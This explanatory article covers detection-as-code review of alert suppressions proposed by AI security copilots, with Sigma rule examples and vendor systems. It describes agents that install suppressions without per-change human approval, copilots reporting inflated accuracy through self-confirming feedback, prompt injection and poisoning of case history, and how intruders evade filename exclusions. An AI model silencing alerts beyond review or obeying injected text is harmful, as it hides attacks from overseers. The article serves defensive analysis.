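# Reviewing AI-proposed alert suppressions and knowledge changes with detection-as-code

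## Detection rules, exclusions and the detection-as-code workflow

Detection-as-code is the practice of keeping security detection content in version control and changing it through tests, review and automated deployment, as software teams do with code. It developed in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for intruders. Raw logs record every program start, logon and network connection, which is more than a team can read, so analysts rely on detection rules. A detection rule is a standing query over log records that raises an alert when a record matches. Analysts begin their work from these alerts.

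Much of the work on detection rules goes into reducing the number of alerts they produce. Analysts write exclusions, which are conditions that stop a rule from alerting on records it would otherwise match, and they change product settings for the same purpose. Any change that keeps alerts from reaching an analyst is called a suppression. Security copilots (AI systems built on language models that investigate alerts, advise analysts or change security content) now propose suppressions as well. An attack covered by a mistaken suppression produces no alert, so nobody has a reason to look for it. This makes the checks before a proposed suppression takes effect very important.

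### From log record to alert

When someone opens a program on a monitored Windows computer, the operating system or a monitoring agent writes a record with named fields for the program's path, its command line, the program that started it and the user account. The record goes to a central store, usually a SIEM (security information and event management system), which checks it against every rule for that kind of record. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) describes a rule's logic as a Boolean combination of tests, each consisting of a field, an operator and a value. If the combination is true, an alert goes into the analysts' queue.

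Most alerts in the analysts' queue are false alarms, and better rules would only partly fix this. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces the problem to Axelsson's result about rare events. Suppose a network produces a million records a day, ten of them from an intruder, and the rules catch all ten but wrongly flag one in a thousand harmless records. The analysts still receive about 1,010 alerts a day, of which ten are real.

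*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the standard source for measured alert volumes. It covers 115.6 million network alerts collected from April 2018 to July 2022 at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its daily figures, often quoted as a range of "24,000 to 134,000", are averages for two different periods. The centre saw about 134,000 alerts a day up to August 2020, a period that included heavy scanning by a botnet, and about 24,000 a day from December 2020, when it had better-tuned rules and a system that blocked some attackers automatically. That system dealt with 44.9 per cent of the later alerts, leaving roughly 13,764 a day for a team of nine.

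The well-known percentages come from the later period only:

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack: the attacker compromised a system or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign match: a correct alert with a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

True attacks therefore accounted for about one alert in 13,000. The benign matches, which Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, included 2.7 million alerts set off by outside testers the centre had engaged to probe its defences and 1.4 million from websites that partner organisations ran on the centre's addresses. The 49 per cent is a minimum, because the researchers counted only cases with clear evidence, and the unknowns may include missed attacks. The data cover only one research institution, which has an unusually open network,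 and leave out alerts from individual computers, the kind in the PowerShell example below.

Analysts at other organisations give a similar account. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then questioned 21 in more depth. They found that most of what the practitioners called false positives were benign matches. In a benign match, the rule correctly detects the behaviour it was written to find, but the behaviour is harmless because of a fact about the organisation, which somebody has to supply.

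### A Sigma rule and its filter

Sigma is an open text format for log detection rules, which a converter translates into the query language of whichever SIEM a team uses. Its public repository, SigmaHQ, holds more than 3,000 rules in its main set and has a history going back to December 2016. Long and Evans found that about 56 per cent of these rules had had their detection logic changed at least once.

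The short rule below looks for encoded PowerShell. PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, accepts a whole script as a block of Base64 text on its command line. Administrators use this to avoid trouble with quotation marks, and attackers use it to hide what a script does. (A production rule would cover more spellings of the option than this one.)

```yaml
title: PowerShell Started With an Encoded Command
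logsource:
  category: process_creation
  product: windows
detection:
  selection:
    Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
    CommandLine|contains: ' -enc'
  filter:
    ParentImage|endswith: '\backupagent.exe'
  condition: selection and not filter
```

All fields in a block must match. If a field lists several values, matching any one of them is enough. So `selection` is true when the new process is PowerShell and its command line contains the encoding option. `ParentImage` is the path of the program that started PowerShell, and `filter` is true when that path ends in the name of a particular backup program.

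Suppose a company's backup tool starts PowerShell in this way 40 times a day. Without the filter, analysts get 40 alerts a day, all benign matches. With the filter added and `selection` unchanged, a record from the backup tool makes both true, so `not filter` is false, the whole condition is false and no alert appears. If a Word document starts the same PowerShell command, `filter` is false and the alert goes out as before.

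Adding such a filter is sensible. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran consider the alternatives for someone with a noisy rule. That person rarely has the authority to remove the backup tool. Rewriting the rule more precisely takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible, since the record may contain nothing that separates good activity from bad. Lowering the alert's severity leaves the same number of alerts in the queue, and deleting the rule gives up its coverage. An exception for one known program takes little work and keeps the rest of the rule working.

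Much depends, though, on how the exception identifies the program. A copilot that has read the closed cases could propose the filter above, which rests on a bare filename. It could also propose this one:

```yaml
  filter:
    ParentImage: 'C:\Program Files\ExampleBackup\backupagent.exe'
    GrandparentImage: 'C:\Windows\System32\services.exe'
    HostGroup: 'backup-servers'
```

Here the rule does not alert only if the backup tool is at its full path in a folder where ordinary users cannot write, the Windows service manager started it, and the computer belongs to the group of backup servers. The fields for the last two conditions exist only if the log source or the SIEM supplies them.

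Both filters remove all 40 daily alerts, so an analyst would notice no difference between them on an ordinary day. The first is easier for an attacker to get past, though. An intruder with no special privileges can do it on any machine in the company by copying any program into a downloads folder, naming it `backupagent.exe` and starting PowerShell from it. To get past the second, the intruder must already be on a backup server, with enough privilege to replace the real program or take control of it.

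Human rule-writers often write weak exclusions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an unprivileged process could satisfy 64.1 per cent of the SigmaHQ exclusions based on file paths by choosing a filename, while 33.0 per cent named a protected location. They studied a shared public rule set that serves many organisations, and did not separate out AI-written exclusions. Still, a language model would learn what a normal exclusion looks like from this sort of material. Attackers can also exploit gaps in rules. The same paper cites Uetz and colleagues, who devised ways around commonly used SIEM rules and got past almost half of them on a company's working network.

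### Where a suppression can live

A suppression can sit in the rule's text, in the settings of the platform that runs the rule, or in notes that a security copilot reads. Any of these could silence alerts about a backup tool, for example, but they leave very different traces.

In rule text, an exclusion may be even less conspicuous than a new filter block. Many mature rules already have a filter with a list of values, and a maintainer can silence one more program by adding a line to the list. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a November 2021 change to a credential theft rule, which detects programs that open the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. A maintainer added `taskhostw.exe`, at its system path, to the rule's list of exempt programs. The change affected one line and left the condition and the number of filters the same, but the rule no longer alerted when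 that program accessed LSASS. About 31 per cent of the narrowing they measured took this form, which cannot be detected by comparing rule structure.

Analysts can add exclusions through platform settings. These have the same effect as exclusions in the rule text, but someone who opens the original rule file will not find them. In Security Onion, a network and log monitoring platform, an analyst types a custom filter into a detection's page, and the software joins it to the rule's original condition with "and not". The manual's example exempts the address of a nightly vulnerability scanner. Nextron Systems' *Sigma* documents a button that adds false-positive filters to a single rule, and Sekoia's *Detection rules* describes two options, alert filters in the product or an edited copy of the Sigma pattern.

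Platforms also throttle, merge and group alerts after a rule has fired. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran use "suppression" only for rule text, not for this handling, though the distinction hardly matters to an analyst waiting on an alert. Merging can also destroy information. The network monitor that Yang and colleagues studied combined an attacker's many scanning alerts into one summary and dropped the list of scanned machines, so the researchers could identify the victims for only 52 per cent of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period. They recovered the missing addresses by matching the alerts against raw connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

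The remaining place is the material a copilot consults when it judges an alert, such as stored instructions, background notes on the organisation and past verdicts. A change to this material is a knowledge edit. For example, someone might save the sentence "Encoded PowerShell from the backup tool is expected". The rule would still fire 40 times a day, and its text and the platform's settings would not change. But if the copilot closes alerts by itself, it could now close these without an analyst seeing them.

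It is hard to say whether that sentence covers the backup tool on an executive's laptop, or a program that merely has the same filename. A Sigma filter always gives the same result for a given record, but a language model may interpret the sentence differently depending on the rest of its context. Plain language can also be wrong. *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow*, a published template in which an AI agent turns analysts' case comments into exclusions, contains a sample comment about a user who is allowed to run the remote-access program ScreenConnect. Taken literally, the comment would exclude every hostname *except* the user's machine, silencing the rule on every other computer in the company. The sample exclusion covers only the user's own machine, which is presumably what the analyst meant. A reviewer can see in the rule file which interpretation the agent chose, whereas a copilot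 that reads the comment directly as background interprets it again for each alert.

All three kinds of suppression are security-sensitive, whatever their size, because they take evidence away from the people who need it while the rule still appears to work. The rule stays enabled under the same title, still fires on other activity, and keeps its labels from ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attack techniques that teams use to chart what they can detect. A dashboard that counts active rules or covered techniques will show no loss. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 84 of the 329 techniques covered by the SigmaHQ rule set have exactly one rule each, so a careless exclusion can leave a gap that no other rule covers. Many organisations copy the SigmaHQ rules, so an exclusion that was right for the environment that prompted it also takes effect in places that have never run the software concerned.

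An intrusion may trigger so few alerts that one suppression hides them all. Yang and colleagues matched 11 successful attacks to the alerts of the same day. In one, someone mined cryptocurrency through an internal account, and the centre's network monitor raised a single related alert on a day with 24,921 alerts in total. An exclusion covering that alert would have removed the monitor's only sign of the attack. The underlying log records usually survive an exclusion, but an investigator can search them only until the organisation deletes them, and would have reason to do so only if something else raised suspicion.

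### The detection-as-code workflow

Security teams kept rules in version control long before the practice was called detection as code. In *Can We Have “Detection as Code”?* (Security Boulevard, 2020), Anton Chuvakin writes that the term does "not exactly" mean loading rules for Snort, a network intrusion detector, into a version-control system, as in 1999. He wanted proper testing, reusable parts and versioned content, so that a team could tell which version of a rule had raised an alert months before. He took the label from "infrastructure as code", the practice of describing servers and networks in machine-readable files. Airbnb's security team already had much of this working. Naglieri's *StreamAlert* (2017) presented the team's open-source detection engine, and the StreamAlert documentation describes rules written in Python that engineers can unit test.

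The security firm Soteria published a white paper on detection-as-code under a slightly different name, now reposted as Magonia's *Detectors as Code*. One of its co-authors dates it to 2019 and, in Magonia's *A Five Year Retrospective on Detection as Code*, calls it the first public paper on the idea, but adds that a few more advanced teams were already working this way in private. By 2025 the practice was familiar enough for the consultancy NVISO to offer step-by-step blueprints in its blog series *Detection Engineering* (2025).

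A change to the backup-tool rule would go through the workflow like this:

1. **Branch.** An engineer or a copilot makes a separate working copy of the rule repository and adds the filter there. The live rule stays as it is.
2. **Pull request.** The author proposes to merge the copy into the main version. The repository shows the change as a difference, line by line, with a reason and a link to the cases behind it.
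3. **Automated checks.** Software validates the syntax, runs the changed rule against sample events that ought to trigger it, and performs a backtest, a run over stored past logs to see which alerts appear or disappear.
4. **Approval.** One or more people read the difference and the test results, then accept, amend or reject the change.
5. **Deployment.** The merge starts a script that installs the new version on the SIEM.

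In the rule-tuning template, the AI agent takes the first two steps by itself. It searches recently closed cases for comments that suggest a change, then finds the rule file, edits it and opens a pull request. The template lists a detection engineer and the head of the SOC as reviewers, plus a security architect for high-risk changes.

Repository settings can make some of this compulsory. Ayenson and Ibarra's *Rolling your own Detections as Code*, slides from the security company Elastic, shows how to protect the main branch so that changes can't be merged until the chosen checks pass. The Soteria paper notes that keeping every old test lets the team rerun them after each round of tuning to check whether the rule still catches the attack it was written for. If someone finds a flaw months later, the team can use the version history to see who made the change and when, restore the earlier version,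 and search the logs from the months in between for anything the rule missed.

This workflow doesn't cover a suppression that never enters the repository. Ayenson and Ibarra describe three arrangements: the repository is the authoritative copy, the SIEM is, or the two synchronise in both directions. Under the last two, an analyst can add an exclusion in the SIEM's interface, and it takes effect before any pull request exists. In the template, a pull request triggers the checks only if it changes a file in the `rules` folder. If a team kept its copilot's notes in another folder of the same repository, someone could propose a new version of the sentence about the backup tool, and the reviewer would have no check results to read before approving it. The checks also run after every merge into the main branch, but they examine detection rules and would skip the notes.

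## How AI systems turn alerts and feedback into proposed changes

Some AI systems that suppress alerts never produce a pull request or anything else a team could hold for review. Vendors and practitioners describe four main ways AI systems turn alerts and analysts' feedback into suppressions.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted rule change | Closed cases, analysts' comments, the rule file | An exclusion, usually in a pull request | Reviewers, before the merge |
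| Inferred instruction | An analyst's comment on one alert | A standing instruction in plain language for a copilot | An administrator or, in some products, the analyst who wrote the comment |
| Past closures as context | Recent closed cases for the same rule | A verdict on the next alert | Nobody approves the history, though an analyst may confirm the verdict |
| Direct write | Alert counts, rule logic, log records | A live suppression | Nobody, once someone has given the agent its task |

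Most of the evidence comes from vendors' documentation and blog posts, which show how the products work but are weak evidence of how well they work. Research doesn't yet fill this gap. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from production or the field.

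### An agent drafts a rule change

The agent in *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* looks only at cases from the last seven days that have comments and that analysts closed as normal behaviour, a false positive or authorised activity. From each comment it extracts the name of the rule, the type of change (an exclusion, a new threshold or different logic) and the field values to exclude. Its pull request contains a link to the case, the analyst's justification, the change itself and the expected effect on the false positive rate.

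The template also includes a weekly job that starts by listing the rules with a false positive rate above 70 per cent. It then searches their cases for analysts' tuning feedback and opens a pull request based on any it finds.

Ayenson, in *Agentic Frameworks*, describes an agent that doesn't need such a comment. It traces many false positives from a rule on Windows login failures to a monitoring script and proposes an exclusion. It can then look for trends in existing exclusions and recommend similar ones for other rules, so one judgement about a script could spread to several detections. Ayenson writes that human oversight remains important, but in his example an engineer only "might review and approve" the agent's changes.

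The quality of a drafted exclusion depends on which details the agent keeps. The template's ScreenConnect exclusion is narrow, but another of its examples excludes alerts from development systems across 10.1.0.0/16, a range of 65,536 addresses, although the template's review checklist warns against excluding entire subnets.

Adding an exclusion to a mature rule is also very easy. As Dhananjeyan and Kumaran explain, many Sigma rules have a condition with a wildcard that matches every filter block whose name starts with a given prefix. An agent can therefore add one new block without editing the condition line. Removing the block later takes more work, because someone has to find out why it was added and whether the reason still holds.

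People still make the decision on this route, but how much they see varies. The template requires approval from named reviewers. Anvilogic's *Automated Detection Tuning*, a vendor page, advertises "one-click fixes" that apply allowlisting changes, and the only approval it describes is the click. *Tuning, Coverage & Continuous Improvement*, a practitioners' guide to levels of AI use in detection work, requires human approval of tuning recommendations at its middle level and describes continuous AI-driven tuning at its highest. The guide also warns against "tuning to silence", where a team reduces false positives by narrowing a rule until it hardly fires. The tuning template is open to this problem because none of its four performance measures (the fall in false positives, the number of rules tuned per week, the share tuned automatically and the frequency of rollbacks) directly counts missed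 attacks.

### A system infers an instruction from comments

Red Canary is a company that monitors its customers' systems and notifies them of suspicious activity, in reports it calls threats. Customers can tell it in plain language what to leave out. Red Canary's *Configure Customizations* (2026) describes explicit instructions, which an administrator writes, and inferred instructions, which the system generates from users' comments. An inferred instruction develops as follows:

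1. A user at the customer marks a threat as authorised behaviour that was not a test, and comments on it.
2. The system turns the comment into a general instruction and lists it in the customer's portal.
3. An administrator sets the instruction to "Active" to approve it, or to "Inactive" to reject it.
4. From then on, an AI system called the Threat Review Agent consults the instruction whenever it evaluates a threat classed as suspicious activity.

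In the documentation's example, a user comments on a Zoom sign-in, explaining that staff may use Zoom from personal devices, even over a VPN, and that conditional access allowed this sign-in. (Conditional access policies check each sign-in, for instance for a trusted device or a second proof of identity.) The system then suggests an instruction to suppress threats for Zoom sign-ins from unmanaged devices, including those from unknown VPNs.

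The suggestion leaves out conditional access, which was part of the user's reason. It also turns an opinion about one sign-in into a policy for all of them. An attacker signing in with a stolen password from their own laptop through a VPN would fit its wording. One of the explicit instructions in the same guide is narrower. It covers three named applications, and only if the user completed multi-factor authentication and a conditional access policy allowed the sign-in. An administrator would have to compare the inferred instruction with the original comment to notice what is missing, because the instruction makes sense on its own.

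Explicit instructions can also have the same weakness as an exclusion based on a bare filename. One example in the guide suppresses any threat whose main process is named "BlackBear", on the grounds that these are known tests.

According to Red Canary's *Customizations*, the agent treats a threat as real unless an instruction justifies suppressing it. It cannot suppress threats classed as malicious or unwanted software, and the company may override an instruction when it is confident that a threat is genuine. The agent comments on each suppressed threat with a link to the instruction it applied. Customers can still look up suppressed threats, but by default these no longer appear in notifications or reports or start automated actions. Only administrators can view or change instructions, so an ordinary user whose comment led to an instruction may never see it. Administrators can also add background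 notes on the organisation, but as of February 2026 these did not yet affect the agent's decisions.

In *The key of AI*, a Red Canary blog post, Straka claims that early-access customers saw up to 80 per cent fewer false positives in identity-related detections. This is a vendor's best-case figure, and the post doesn't report whether detections of real threats also fell.

Microsoft has a similar mechanism in the Security Alert Triage Agent for its Defender products, but the analyst who gives the feedback also decides whether the agent uses it. The agent judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious, and closes the alert if it finds a false alarm. An analyst who disagrees can change the classification, write a reason and choose to teach the agent. The system draws a "lesson" from the reason, checks that it is relevant and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback, and shows it to the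 analyst. If the analyst saves the lesson, the agent applies it to similar emails without a second person's approval.

The analyst sees the system's interpretation while the case is fresh, which is an advantage over an administrator reading it later. But correcting a lesson is harder than saving one, because only a Security Administrator can reject saved feedback. An early mistake can also block a later correction, because the system reports a conflict if a second analyst tries to teach the agent the opposite. That analyst then has to reword the new feedback or get the old feedback rejected. Microsoft currently offers this kind of teaching only for email and collaboration alerts.

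### Past closures become context for the next verdict

In August 2026, Elastic, which makes security software, described how it gives the results of recent cases to a copilot in its own operations centre. When a rule raises an alert, a workflow fetches the rule's investigation guide, which the engineers who wrote the rule filled in. It also fetches the user's details from the personnel system, such as whether they joined within the last 90 days or are about to leave. It then looks up cases from the past 30 days in which analysts handled alerts from the same rule.

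Three AI agents then work in sequence:

- The **Pattern Finder** compares the alert with the past cases. It reports what percentage of recent cases were false positives or benign, and whether the activity is rare or common.
- The **Investigation Agent** reads that report and the investigation guide, searches the logs and reaches a verdict.
- The **Summarizer** writes the comment that the analyst sees in the case and in the team's Slack channel.

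In its prompt for the Pattern Finder, Elastic says that the closing reason an analyst picked for an old case "should be seen as the truth", as should the analyst's written summary. The agent also receives its predecessors' verdicts and summaries and is instructed to consider whether the AI is usually correct on this type of case. If an analyst closed an earlier case as a false positive after the AI had called it suspicious, the agent can read the analyst's notes to find out why.

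Each closed case adds a verdict to the material that the copilot reads next time. Each closure is therefore a knowledge edit, but no one has proposed a suppression or any other change that someone could accept or reject. The analyst is deciding about one alert and may not be thinking about the next 30 days of alerts from that rule. The case itself is the only thing available to put in a change record.

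In this pipeline an analyst still closes the case, but a companion post from Elastic describes a version that can close alerts without one. Its Initial Triage agent receives background facts, including whether analysts marked any recent case that shares details with the alert as a false positive for the same alert. If the agent returns "False Positive" with high confidence, the workflow closes the alert without opening a case. Past closures can therefore help keep an alert from reaching a person, which is effectively a suppression.

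Elastic is more cautious in the product it sells. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* explains that version 9.5 also uses a rule's past resolutions, but doesn't close alerts automatically until a customer enables this and sets a confidence threshold. Elastic advises customers to begin with notes and tags, and to monitor missed attacks more closely than queue length. When the product drafts a new detection rule, an analyst must explicitly approve it. If a customer enables automatic closing, a person therefore checks each rule the product drafts but not each alert it closes.

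### An agent writes the suppression itself

LimaCharlie sells a platform on which AI agents can operate a customer's security tools directly. *Agentic AI Security* (Ballmer, 2026), a company blog post from March, shows a user asking an agent, in a single request, to investigate the three noisiest rules in a test account, and to create, apply and test a false positive rule for each if the agent has "high confidence they are benign".

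The agent ranks the rules by number of alerts, examines the activity behind the top three and classifies it as benign. It then writes three suppression rules, installs them in the live account and tests them. Ballmer's selling point is that the product doesn't "surface recommendations and wait".

A person authorised the work before anyone knew which rules the agent would pick, what it would conclude or how broad the suppressions would be. The agent's confidence then took the place of approval for the specific suppressions. The final test, as Ballmer describes it, confirms only that the unwanted alerts stop, so a suppression that is far too broad would pass. Checking whether the rule still catches attacks requires separate automated tests, which a detection-as-code pipeline can run.

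Vectra AI's *Why triage alerts* describes a feature that, once a customer has enabled it in the settings, creates triage rules without any action from an analyst. Activity that matches a rule remains available in the platform but no longer affects the risk score of the computer or account concerned. The company claims that this reduces the detections an analyst would need to investigate by over 80 per cent. Like Red Canary's figure, this measures how much the system removed.

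### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Elastic reports that its copilot's "verdict correctness" rose from 60 to 92 per cent after it added the investigation guides, personnel data and past cases. Elastic measures correctness by comparing the AI's verdict with the closing reason the analyst chose. The text doesn't include the number of cases, a separate result for real attacks or an independent check of the analysts' closing reasons. Elastic made several changes at once, so the figures don't show how much the past cases contributed.

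When correctness was about 60 per cent, Elastic's analysts had stopped reading the AI summaries because they didn't trust them, so their closing reasons were largely their own. After the changes, they began to check the summary and close the case straight away. Elastic added a Slack button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes, tags the case and closes it.

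Some of the rise could therefore come from analysts following the AI's answer. This is an inference from the way Elastic measures the figure, and nothing in the post shows how often it happened. Suppose that analysts accept the verdict without checking it in a share *c* of cases, and that in the other cases they agree with it at some rate *b*. Total agreement is then:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

If *b* stays at the original 60 per cent and *c* is 80 per cent, agreement is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. So a copilot that had not improved could reach 92 per cent agreement if analysts accepted four verdicts in five unchecked. That is an extreme case, and the added context about who a user is and what a rule is for probably did improve the verdicts. But better verdicts, less checking or any mixture of the two could produce the same figure. Elastic could separate the two effects by having analysts judge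 a sample of cases before they see the AI's verdict.

This can happen even when analysts are careful. When summaries are clear and usually right, busy analysts have little reason to repeat the investigation, and automation bias makes them even less likely to.

The effect grows when the system learns from the result. When an analyst accepts a wrong verdict, the case records it as the analyst's own, and the prompt for the next case presents it as correct. The history also suggests that the AI is usually right about this type of alert. If the button's closing notes go into the field for the analyst's summary, the copilot may later receive its own explanation as if an analyst had written it. This feedback is self-confirming because the system's output becomes evidence that the output was right. Elastic's box for reporting AI mistakes helps counter this, as does an analyst choosing a different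 closing reason, but both depend on someone noticing the error.

Other vendors measure accuracy in a similar way. CrowdStrike claims 98 per cent triage accuracy for its Charlotte AI, which it defines in a footnote as how often the AI's decisions match those of the company's own expert analysts. Those analysts' decisions also help train the underlying models. Expert judgement is a sensible standard if it is independent, but CrowdStrike doesn't say in the footnote whether the analysts saw Charlotte AI's decisions before making their own.

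### Where outsiders can influence the inputs

All four routes depend on material that outsiders partly write. A log record can contain filenames, command lines, computer names and web addresses chosen by an intruder. The sender writes the text of an email that an employee reports as suspicious, and Microsoft's guidance encourages analysts to refer to the subject, sender and message text when they teach the agent. Analysts' comments come from inside the organisation but often include pasted log text or parts of an email.

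One way outsiders can use this material is prompt injection, in which text inside the data works as an instruction to the language model. Elastic lists this among the failures that a language model introduces and an ordinary database query doesn't. Elastic argues that injected content cannot override the behaviour of its Pattern Finder because that agent has no tools. Without tools, the agent can't run searches or change settings, but misleading text can still affect its conclusion, which the Investigation Agent then reads.

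The other way requires no hidden instructions. An intruder can make malicious activity resemble activity that analysts regularly close, for example by imitating a familiar program name. Someone who can repeatedly trigger a rule with harmless actions could also fill its history with benign closures, or make it noisy enough for an agent to consider suppressing it. The log records and the analysts' verdicts on the harmless alerts would be correct, but the system would generalise wrongly from them.

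### From one mistaken closure to a standing suppression

A copilot can make the first mistaken closure even when nobody has tampered with its inputs. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common ways of organising a language model's investigation on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a simulated attack. Every approach dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2 per cent.

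The models often treated a lack of results as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their chosen searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. Asking a model to review its own work increased errors. In one approach, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

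AIDA, the researchers' own design, missed only 3.1 per cent by having a separate agent challenge each proposed decision and by requiring stronger evidence for dismissal. It sent 18.4 per cent of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the others. These results come from one scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an attacker scanning a website, so they may not carry over to quieter intrusions. The test also didn't include a history of past closures.

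Suppose the company whose backup tool starts encoded PowerShell 40 times a day has no filter on the rule yet. Over 30 days, analysts have correctly closed 1,200 alerts from the backup servers as benign matches. Then an intruder on an employee's laptop runs a program named `backupagent.exe` from the downloads folder, and that program starts encoded PowerShell.

The copilot looks up the rule's history and finds 1,200 alerts closed as benign. It searches for other suspicious activity on the laptop, finds no records, and labels the alert a false positive. An analyst who has seen the same verdict all week accepts it with one click. The case closes with a note that this was expected backup activity.

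That one case changes which exclusion seems best. Before it, the stricter backup-tool filter, which covers only the backup servers, would have removed every closed alert. Now that filter would miss one of 1,201 alerts, while a filter on the filename alone would remove them all. An agent looking for what the false positives have in common would have a reason to choose the weaker filename filter. The agent could correctly state in its pull request that analysts had closed every matching alert as benign.

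The other routes have much the same result. A system that infers instructions could turn the closing note into "suppress encoded PowerShell from the backup tool", without mentioning servers. An agent with permission to write suppressions could identify the rule as one of the noisiest, add the filename filter and confirm that the alerts had stopped. A copilot that reads past closures wouldn't need to write anything, because its history would now include a laptop on which this activity had apparently been fine.

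In Elastic's pipeline, the mistaken case would drop out of the lookup after 30 days. But if the copilot had by then closed another alert from the laptop based on that case, the new closure would start another 30 days. An exclusion in the rule has no time limit unless someone sets one. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7 per cent of the human-written exclusions they studied were still in force three years after they were added.

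## Recording each change in version control

In the backup-tool example, the agent could truthfully write in its pull request that analysts had closed every matching alert as benign. To check that claim, a reviewer needs to know which alerts the agent counted, who closed them and which machines they came from. Version control keeps this information only if someone writes it down, and people who write detection rules often don't.

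### What a rule's history contains

Most teams use Git, a version-control program that saves each change as a commit. A commit holds the changed files, an author, a date and a message. Git can show which commit last changed each line, and can undo a commit by adding a new one that reverses it.

People usually give the reason for a change in the commit message, but it can have very little detail. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran quote the full message for the 2021 change that exempted `taskhostw.exe` from the credential theft rule: "fix: FPs noticed with Aurora". "FPs" are false positives, and Aurora is a program that runs Sigma rules on individual computers. The maintainer didn't identify an alert or a machine, or explain why `taskhostw.exe` was opening LSASS.

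A fuller reason lets a reviewer catch more problems. In December 2022 the same maintainer changed a SigmaHQ rule that alerts when someone deletes or disables an important scheduled task in Windows, such as those for BitLocker disk encryption or the Defender antivirus. He excluded all machine accounts, which Windows itself uses to act, and explained in a comment that Defender upgrades remove and re-add its tasks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran consider the fix proportionate. But the comment covers only Defender, while the exclusion applies to all seven entries in the rule's list of tasks. An intruder with system-level privileges also acts as the machine account, and could now delete the BitLocker task without triggering an alert. A reviewer could spot this just by comparing the comment with the exclusion.

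Reviewers also have to find suppressions in the history. Long and Evans counted 146,566 revisions in SigmaHQ and the public rule collection of Splunk, a SIEM vendor. Only 12,902 of them, about 9 per cent, changed the detection logic. Most of the others changed things like metadata and formatting. An exclusion is easy to miss in a commit that also reformats the file, so each suppression should have its own commit.

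Git's author field doesn't reliably show who made a change, because Git accepts whatever name the committing program supplies. An agent running with an engineer's settings therefore commits under the engineer's name.

After a suppression's commit is reverted, someone still has to search the old logs for what the rule missed. Similarly, according to Red Canary's *Timeline Shows Threat Suppressed by Threat Review Agent*, customers can reopen a threat that the agent wrongly suppressed, but this doesn't start the automated actions that normally follow a published threat.

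### A record that a reviewer can check

*Applying software engineering discipline to threat detection* (2026), a practitioner's post, lists the details that each rule needs, including its author, last review date and expected false positive rate. According to the post, nobody wants to change a repository of 500 rules that lacks these details. A suppression needs different details, because a reviewer has to judge the reason for hiding particular alerts.

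This is what a record could look like for the stricter backup-tool filter, with invented names and numbers:

```yaml
id: SUP-0117
rule: 5b1e0c7a   # permanent ID of the encoded PowerShell rule
scope: this rule only, on the four backup servers
match:
  ParentImage: 'C:\Program Files\ExampleBackup\backupagent.exe'
  GrandparentImage: 'C:\Windows\System32\services.exe'
  HostGroup: 'backup-servers'
reason: The backup tool runs its jobs as encoded PowerShell scripts.
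evidence:
  period: 2026-09-01 to 2026-09-30
  closed_alerts_covered: 1200        # IDs in SUP-0117.csv
  closed_alerts_not_covered: A-88213 # laptop, downloads folder
proposed_by:
  system: rule-tuning agent 2.3
  model: example-model-2026-08-14
prompted_by: jbrandt, closing note on case 5120
owner: hkessler, Windows detection
expires: 2026-12-31
```

`scope` is a person's description of where the change should apply, and `match` is the condition the software evaluates. They overlap so that a reviewer can compare them and look for a mismatch like the one in the scheduled-task rule. The record identifies the rule by its permanent ID because files move. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had to trace rules by their IDs for the same reason.

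The evidence lists the alerts the filter covers and any it leaves out that analysts closed for the same reason. The alert from the intruder's laptop therefore appears on its own line, and a reviewer might well ask why a backup program was in a downloads folder. If the agent had proposed the weaker filename filter, it would have reported 1,201 alerts covered and none left out, and the laptop's alert would have been one row in a long file. Breaking the count down by machine group would make it stand out again.

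Identifiers also help after something goes wrong. Suppose an investigator later learns that alert A-88213 was a real intrusion. Searching for that ID finds every suppression that relied on it or nearly did. The team can also search for changes prompted by an analyst whose account was compromised, or written by a model version later found to make a particular mistake. Logs may be gone by then, so the evidence file should hold copies of the important fields as well as the IDs.

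`owner` is the person who answers for the exclusion once it is live. That person may not have been involved in the case that prompted it. Lopes (2026), in *Prepare Your SOC for AI*, recommends an owner and an expiry for every automatic closing rule, because without an owner nobody can explain why the rule exists. How long a suppression should last is decided at its later re-review.

Software should fill in as many of these fields as possible. A language model asked for a reason will produce a plausible one whether or not it has good evidence, whereas the pipeline can copy the model version and alert IDs from its own logs. The pipeline can also reject incomplete records. *The Engineer's Guide to Elastic Detections as Code*, by Forte and Ignatovych, includes a short test that fails if a team's own rule has no tag naming the team responsible for it. A similar test could require an owner, evidence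 and an expiry, but it would only check that the fields aren't empty.

An intruder who reads a repository of such records can learn exactly what to imitate to avoid each rule, so the team should restrict who can read it.

### A published tuning runbook

*Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* shows how much of this a ready-made process includes. It demonstrates the process on invented cases, so it can't show how well the process works in a real SOC.

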